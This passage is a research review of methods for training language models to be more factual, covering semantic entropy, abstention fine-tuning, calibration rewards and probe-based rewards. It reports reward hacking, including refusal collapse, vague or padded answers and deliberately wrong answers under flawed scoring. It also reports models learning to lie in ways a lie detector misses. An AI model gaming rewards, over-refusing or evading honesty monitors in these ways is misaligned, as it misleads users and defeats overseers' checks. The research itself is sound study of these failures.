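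Yu and colleagues argue that the kind of uncertainty matters more than the amount. With an answer key, one can split the entropy of a model's answers exactly:

H = H(right or wrong) + P(right) × H(among right answers) + P(wrong) × H(among wrong answers)

For the meanings in the Australian example, if Canberra is correct, this is 0.673 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.562 = 0.898 nats. If Sydney is correct, the terms change but the total is the same, 0.611 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.410 = 0.898 nats.

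A maths problem may have several valid solutions, so the middle term can be large, and a general entropy penalty would reduce it along with the other terms. In their experiments, wrong solutions had higher average token entropy than right ones for all twelve trained models. This supports using entropy to detect errors, but training also reduced the variety of valid strategies wherever they could measure it. A penalty that reduced only the uncertainty among wrong answers would need an answer key to identify them.

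### Extra samples and noisy credit

Sampling adds less computation in training than in detection, because GRPO already draws a group of answers. Computing semantic entropy then only requires grouping those answers by meaning, which is easy when a program can compare final answers. DEEPO's updates took 18% longer than GRPO's, partly because hints require extra answers.

Small groups make the reward noisy, in addition to the usual bias in entropy estimates. If a model answers Canberra with probability 0.6, Sydney with 0.3 and Melbourne with 0.1, about 15% of groups of seven contain more Sydneys than Canberras, and EMPO's reward would then be higher for Sydney. Groups this small also often contain no examples of rare meanings, so training may not reinforce a right answer that the model seldom gives.

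GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, regardless of how much each token contributed to the reward. In "It's Canberra.", the full stop gets the same 0.78 under the share reward as the name of the city. In a 500-token solution, a wrong step gets the same positive advantage as the right ones if the final answer matches the majority.

One remedy is to update only the tokens that matter most. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this for models that read images in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*. They measured how much each token depended on the image by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities given the real image and given an uninformative version. They then updated only the 40% of tokens that depended on the image most. They report higher accuracy and faster training, although both their method and the baseline included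 a small entropy penalty for stability. For text without an image, token entropy could help locate important choices, but it would also select tokens where only the wording is uncertain, such as the first word of "It's Canberra."

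## Training on labels, stated confidence and probes

A model trained to lower its own entropy tends to settle on its most common answer, whether or not that answer is true. Developers can instead use entropy to teach a model to decline questions on which its answers vary. They can also replace entropy by scoring the model's stated confidence against an answer key, or by rewarding the model according to a probe trained on fact-checked claims. A model can game any of these signals, though some are harder to game than others.

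### Learning to decline

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, taught Llama 3 8B when to say "I don't know":

1. For each training question, save one answer drawn at temperature 0.1, then draw ten more at temperature 1.
2. Compute the semantic entropy of the ten.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, pair the question with the reply "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, pair it with the saved answer.
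4. Fine-tune the model to give these replies.

The ten answers about the capital of Australia have an entropy of 0.90 nats. With a threshold of 0.75, the model would learn to decline the question, and with a threshold of 1 it would learn to answer "Canberra".

This method is hard to game because it computes the entropies once, before training, so the model can't improve its training objective by lowering them. But it doesn't correct confident errors, and a model that answers "Sydney" in every sample learns to keep giving that answer.

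Counting only mistakes would favour a model that declined every question, so Tjandra and colleagues propose the accuracy-engagement distance (AED). If a model answers C of D questions correctly and I incorrectly, then

AED = √{[I² + (D − C)²] / (2D²)}

The AED is 0 for a model that gets everything right and 1 for one that gets everything wrong. In the paper's example, a model that answers all 2,500 questions with 70% accuracy has an AED of 0.30, while one that answers only ten of them with the same accuracy has an AED of 0.71. If a model currently answers every question, declining one improves its AED only if its answer is more likely wrong than right. This threshold may suit trivia, but a medical service might want its model to decline even when it is 80% confident.

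The table gives average AEDs, where lower is better. Two earlier methods serve as comparisons. One trains the model to decline questions it got wrong, and the other uses the entropy of the exact strings.

| Questions | Original model | Semantic entropy | Wrong answers | String entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, familiar data | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.438 |
| Sentence answers, familiar data | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.521 |
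| Short answers, new data | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.485 |
| Sentence answers, new data | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.541 |

The paper's claimed reduction in hallucination rates of up to 30.1% is the fall in AED from 0.521 with the string method to 0.364 with semantic entropy. The string method works badly on sentences because their wording varies. Compared with the original model on familiar data, semantic entropy lowered the AED by only 4% for sentences and 8% for short answers. The gain for sentences also depended on using Llama 3 70B to judge which answers matched. With the much smaller DeBERTa, the AED for sentences was 0.411, worse than with no training, while the AED for short answers hardly changed.

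The results on familiar data are probably slightly inflated, because the team chose the threshold on the same questions it used for testing. The team also needed the correct answers to choose the threshold, so the method needs some labels.

### Declining too much and answering vaguely

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for declining to answer. KnowRL, for example, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance p of being right satisfies 2p − (1 − p) > 1, or p > 2/3. This is equivalent to the marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 2/3.

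The incentive is sensible, but a model may learn to decline everything because that is easier. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including KnowRL. Their KnowRL runs collapsed into refusals whenever they used the published code's learning rate or skipped the supervised training that normally comes first.

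A model can also look more accurate because it declines more questions. In the same study, a method called FLAME raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 18.1% to 21.5% on 1,000 hard factual questions. But the share of questions the model declined also rose, from 81.2% to 85.1%, and the number it got right fell from 34 to 32.

Vagueness is harder to catch. If a developer rewarded low semantic entropy, a model asked for the capital of Australia could reply "a city in south-eastern Australia" every time. The entropy would be zero and the answer would be true, but it wouldn't name the capital. A marker with an answer key should reject it, but a fact-checker who asks only whether each claim is true would accept it.

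### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write an answer followed by a number for its confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The subtracted part is the simpler Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by stating its real confidence.

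Suppose that, given the information available to the model, Canberra has a 0.6 chance of being right and Sydney 0.3. The table gives the average reward for several strategies under the original scheme and two alternatives, one that scores only the confidence and one that replaces the Brier score with log loss.

| Strategy | RLCR | Brier score only | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say Canberra, state 60% | 0.360 | −0.240 | −0.073 |
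| Say Canberra, state 99% | 0.208 | −0.392 | −1.248 |
| Say Sydney, state 30% | 0.090 | −0.210 | −0.311 |
| Give an answer known to be wrong, state 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under RLCR, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and honestly state the probability p that it is. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Under both alternatives, the best strategy is to give a wrong answer on purpose. Damani and colleagues point out that some earlier methods had this weakness because they scored only confidence.

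In the version with log loss, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than the model's best answer whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight lowers that threshold, but log loss has no upper limit, so a deliberately wrong answer still scores better on hard enough questions, however large the weight.

RLCR can train a model even when every answer in a group is wrong, which a reward for correctness alone cannot do. The wrong answer "Sydney" gets a reward of −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.25 at 50%, so the model learns to state lower confidence even if it never finds the right answer.

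### Accuracy and calibration after RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and they removed some or all of the relevant ones from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

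| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's accuracy and calibration error add up to 1, so its stated confidence must have been nearly 100% on almost every question. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On maths, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%). The calibration error on new tasks was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

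A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated a confidence of 62.1% would have no calibration error, and its Brier score would be 0.235. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, which is only slightly better. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the model trained on correctness alone, so its stated confidence carries some information about whether an individual answer is right.

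The reward seems to affect calibration more than the instructions do. Prompting the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

### When stated confidence doesn't move

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that when training compares the answers in a group, the model learns only from the confidence values it samples. If it states 95% on every answer, this training can teach it to be right more often but not to state a different number.

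*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports training Qwen3 14B on trivia questions for 437 steps with a reward like RLCR's. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had done little tuning, so the result shows that the method can fail but not that it usually does.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written confidence number with a differentiable readout, so training no longer depends on the model sampling a better number. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number and adds a second one for the model's confidence in its reasoning.

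Under RLCR, a right answer with 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests that this overlap may make training less stable and proposes a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

### Using probes as rewards

RLCR needs an answer key, and long answers rarely have one. A developer could have a grader search the web for every claim, but this is slow and expensive when training needs millions of judgements. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) train probes to imitate such a grader and use the probes' outputs as the reward.

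They worked with Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for detailed answers, from Obeso and colleagues' dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and couldn't classify the rest. The team then trained four probes on Gemma's activations. Two monitor answers, one by locating claims and the other by estimating the chance that a claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction resolves an error.

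Training works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and the monitoring probes flag claims that are probably false.
2. In a separate prompt, the model chooses whether to keep, correct or retract each flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so. It writes 32 versions.
3. A reward probe scores each correction or retraction. The original Gemma also checks that the passage is readable and specific, and the reward drops to zero or below if it isn't.
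4. Reinforcement learning makes the better versions more likely.

When the trained model is used, the system inserts the passage into the answer after the flagged claim, and the model continues writing from there. With best-of-32 sampling, the model writes 32 versions of the passage, and a majority vote among them decides whether to keep, correct or retract the claim. The system then uses the version with the highest probe score among those that chose the winning action.

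### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, as judged by Gemini. The published counts show how this breaks down:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original count |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without corrections | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
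| After counting the errors that corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part comes from how corrections affect the rest of the answer. After a passage like "actually, let me check that", the model makes fewer false claims. The last 13 points are a net figure, because the corrections resolved about 3.1 errors per answer but also spoiled about 0.9 true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake.

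Much of this reduction doesn't require reinforcement learning. With the same monitoring, the original Gemma achieved a 31% reduction by writing its own corrections. Based on the published counts, the trained model achieves a reduction of about 57% with a single version of each correction, so best-of-32 sampling adds little.

Only the 10-point improvement remains if someone uses the trained model without the probes. This improvement is a side effect, because the reward applied only to the correction passages, not directly to the claims in the original answer. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original model 63.6, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

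The system still leaves many errors in place. The monitor caught 56% of the false claims. Of those it caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%. A retraction counts as a success, although it does not give the reader the correct fact.

The reward also led Gemma to drop true claims, because a passage that kept a flagged claim received no reward even if the claim was true. Before training, Gemma kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged. Afterwards it kept almost none. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text. One such answer alternated between describing a Supreme Court case and stating that the model had never heard of it.

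Prasad and colleagues estimate that running the reward probes for the first 300 updates cost $3,818. Having Gemini grade the same passages would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times as much. This comparison excludes the cost of training the probes. To produce the training labels, Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 passages. At the same price per request, those labels would cost roughly $60,000. With that cost included, grading with Gemini would be about five times as expensive as using the probes for a single training run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

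Asking Gemma to grade its own corrections in words would be cheaper, but when the team trained a model on such grades in an earlier version of the project, the model hallucinated more than before. Gemma's activations apparently contain information about errors that its written judgements don't.

### Why the reward probes read the original model

A probe's score depends on the activations, and training changes the weights that produce them, so training can lower the score without changing the text. In the earlier example, the probe gave a 0.62 chance of error for a hidden state of 2 and −1. If training changed the weights so that the same text produced 0 and −1, the probe's output would fall to 0.25.

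This is most likely if the software differentiates through the probe, because the gradient shows how to shift the activations. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number, so it doesn't optimize the activations directly. The activations can still drift as the weights change, and training can make the model more likely to write text that produces misleading activations.

Prasad and colleagues avoid the problem by running the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applying the reward probes to that copy's activations. The trained model cannot change the copy's weights, so it can raise its reward only by writing different text. It could still produce false text that the probes score as true. As a further safeguard, the team adds a KL divergence penalty, using the K1 estimator in the reward as Shah and colleagues recommend. However, the team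 replaces the reference model with the current one partway through training, which lets the trained model move further from the original.

The results suggest that the safeguards worked in this case. Gemini's verdicts improved along with the reward during training, so the model wasn't merely learning to raise the probes' scores. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections when run on the trained model's own activations, which means those activations hadn't become misleading. Prasad and colleagues accept that this might change with more training.

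A model can still learn to evade a detector that reads a frozen copy, though. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector that also read the original model's activations. The detector helped label training examples, and undetected lies scored higher than the truth. When the detector caught most lies, or when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to an honest reference model, training produced mostly honest models. With a weaker detector and a weaker penalty, it produced models that lied most of the time in ways the detector missed. Training on a fixed set of examples was safer than letting the model explore.

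This was a harsher test than that of Prasad and colleagues, whose reward didn't favour false answers. But ordinary training can also favour false answers, when human graders prefer an answer that sounds good to one that is true. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training and using it to check whether the model has adapted to the monitor used in training.

### Independent fact-checking

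Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to label the data for the probes and to judge the final results. They checked over 500 examples by hand, but a model could still have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. Stacey and colleagues found that a probe trained on one grader's labels can perform no better than chance when another grader marks the answers.

A stronger test would take new questions and have different fact-checkers examine answers from the original and the trained model without knowing which wrote which. They would need to count true claims and irrelevant ones as well as errors. If the reward had improved, their findings would help to explain why:

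| What independent checkers find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer errors, and as many true and relevant claims | The model has become more truthful |
| As many errors as before | The model has learned to satisfy the reward |
| Fewer errors, but also fewer true claims | The model has become more cautious or brief |
| As many errors, but more true and trivial claims | The model is padding its answers |

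If the penalty depends on the share of claims that are false, a model can lower it by padding its answer with obvious truths. An answer with two false claims out of ten has an error rate of 20%, and adding ten true claims cuts it to 10%. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, identifies this problem and gives less weight to less important claims.

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and checked its long answers against web searches. None of the methods made the model substantially more factual. FAITH uses semantic entropy to estimate whether the model knows an answer, and bases the reward on that estimate. In the reproduction, the model trained with FAITH had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. But it had learned to give one-word answers, and averaged 0.4 supported claims per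 biography, down from 12.0. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 17.0%.

Another method, FactGRPO, rewards supported claims even when they have little to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues found such claims in 36% of its biographies and describe this as reward hacking. The evidence that training added these claims is weak, because the rate was at least as high for the other methods that wrote long answers. The team also trained each method only once, with a smaller training budget than the original papers used, which limits the overall results.

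Fact-checkers make mistakes too. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It often rejected claims wrongly because it had failed to find evidence for them. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points, a much larger change than most of the training methods produced.

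Detecting a small improvement therefore requires checking many claims. Training alone lowered the share of Gemma's claims that were false from about 28% to 25%. To detect a difference of that size reliably, checkers would have to examine roughly 4,000 claims from each model, and more if errors cluster in particular answers. A few hundred would be enough to confirm a 58% reduction. The check also stays independent only if developers don't train on it or use it to choose among many training runs, because either would make it another target of optimization.
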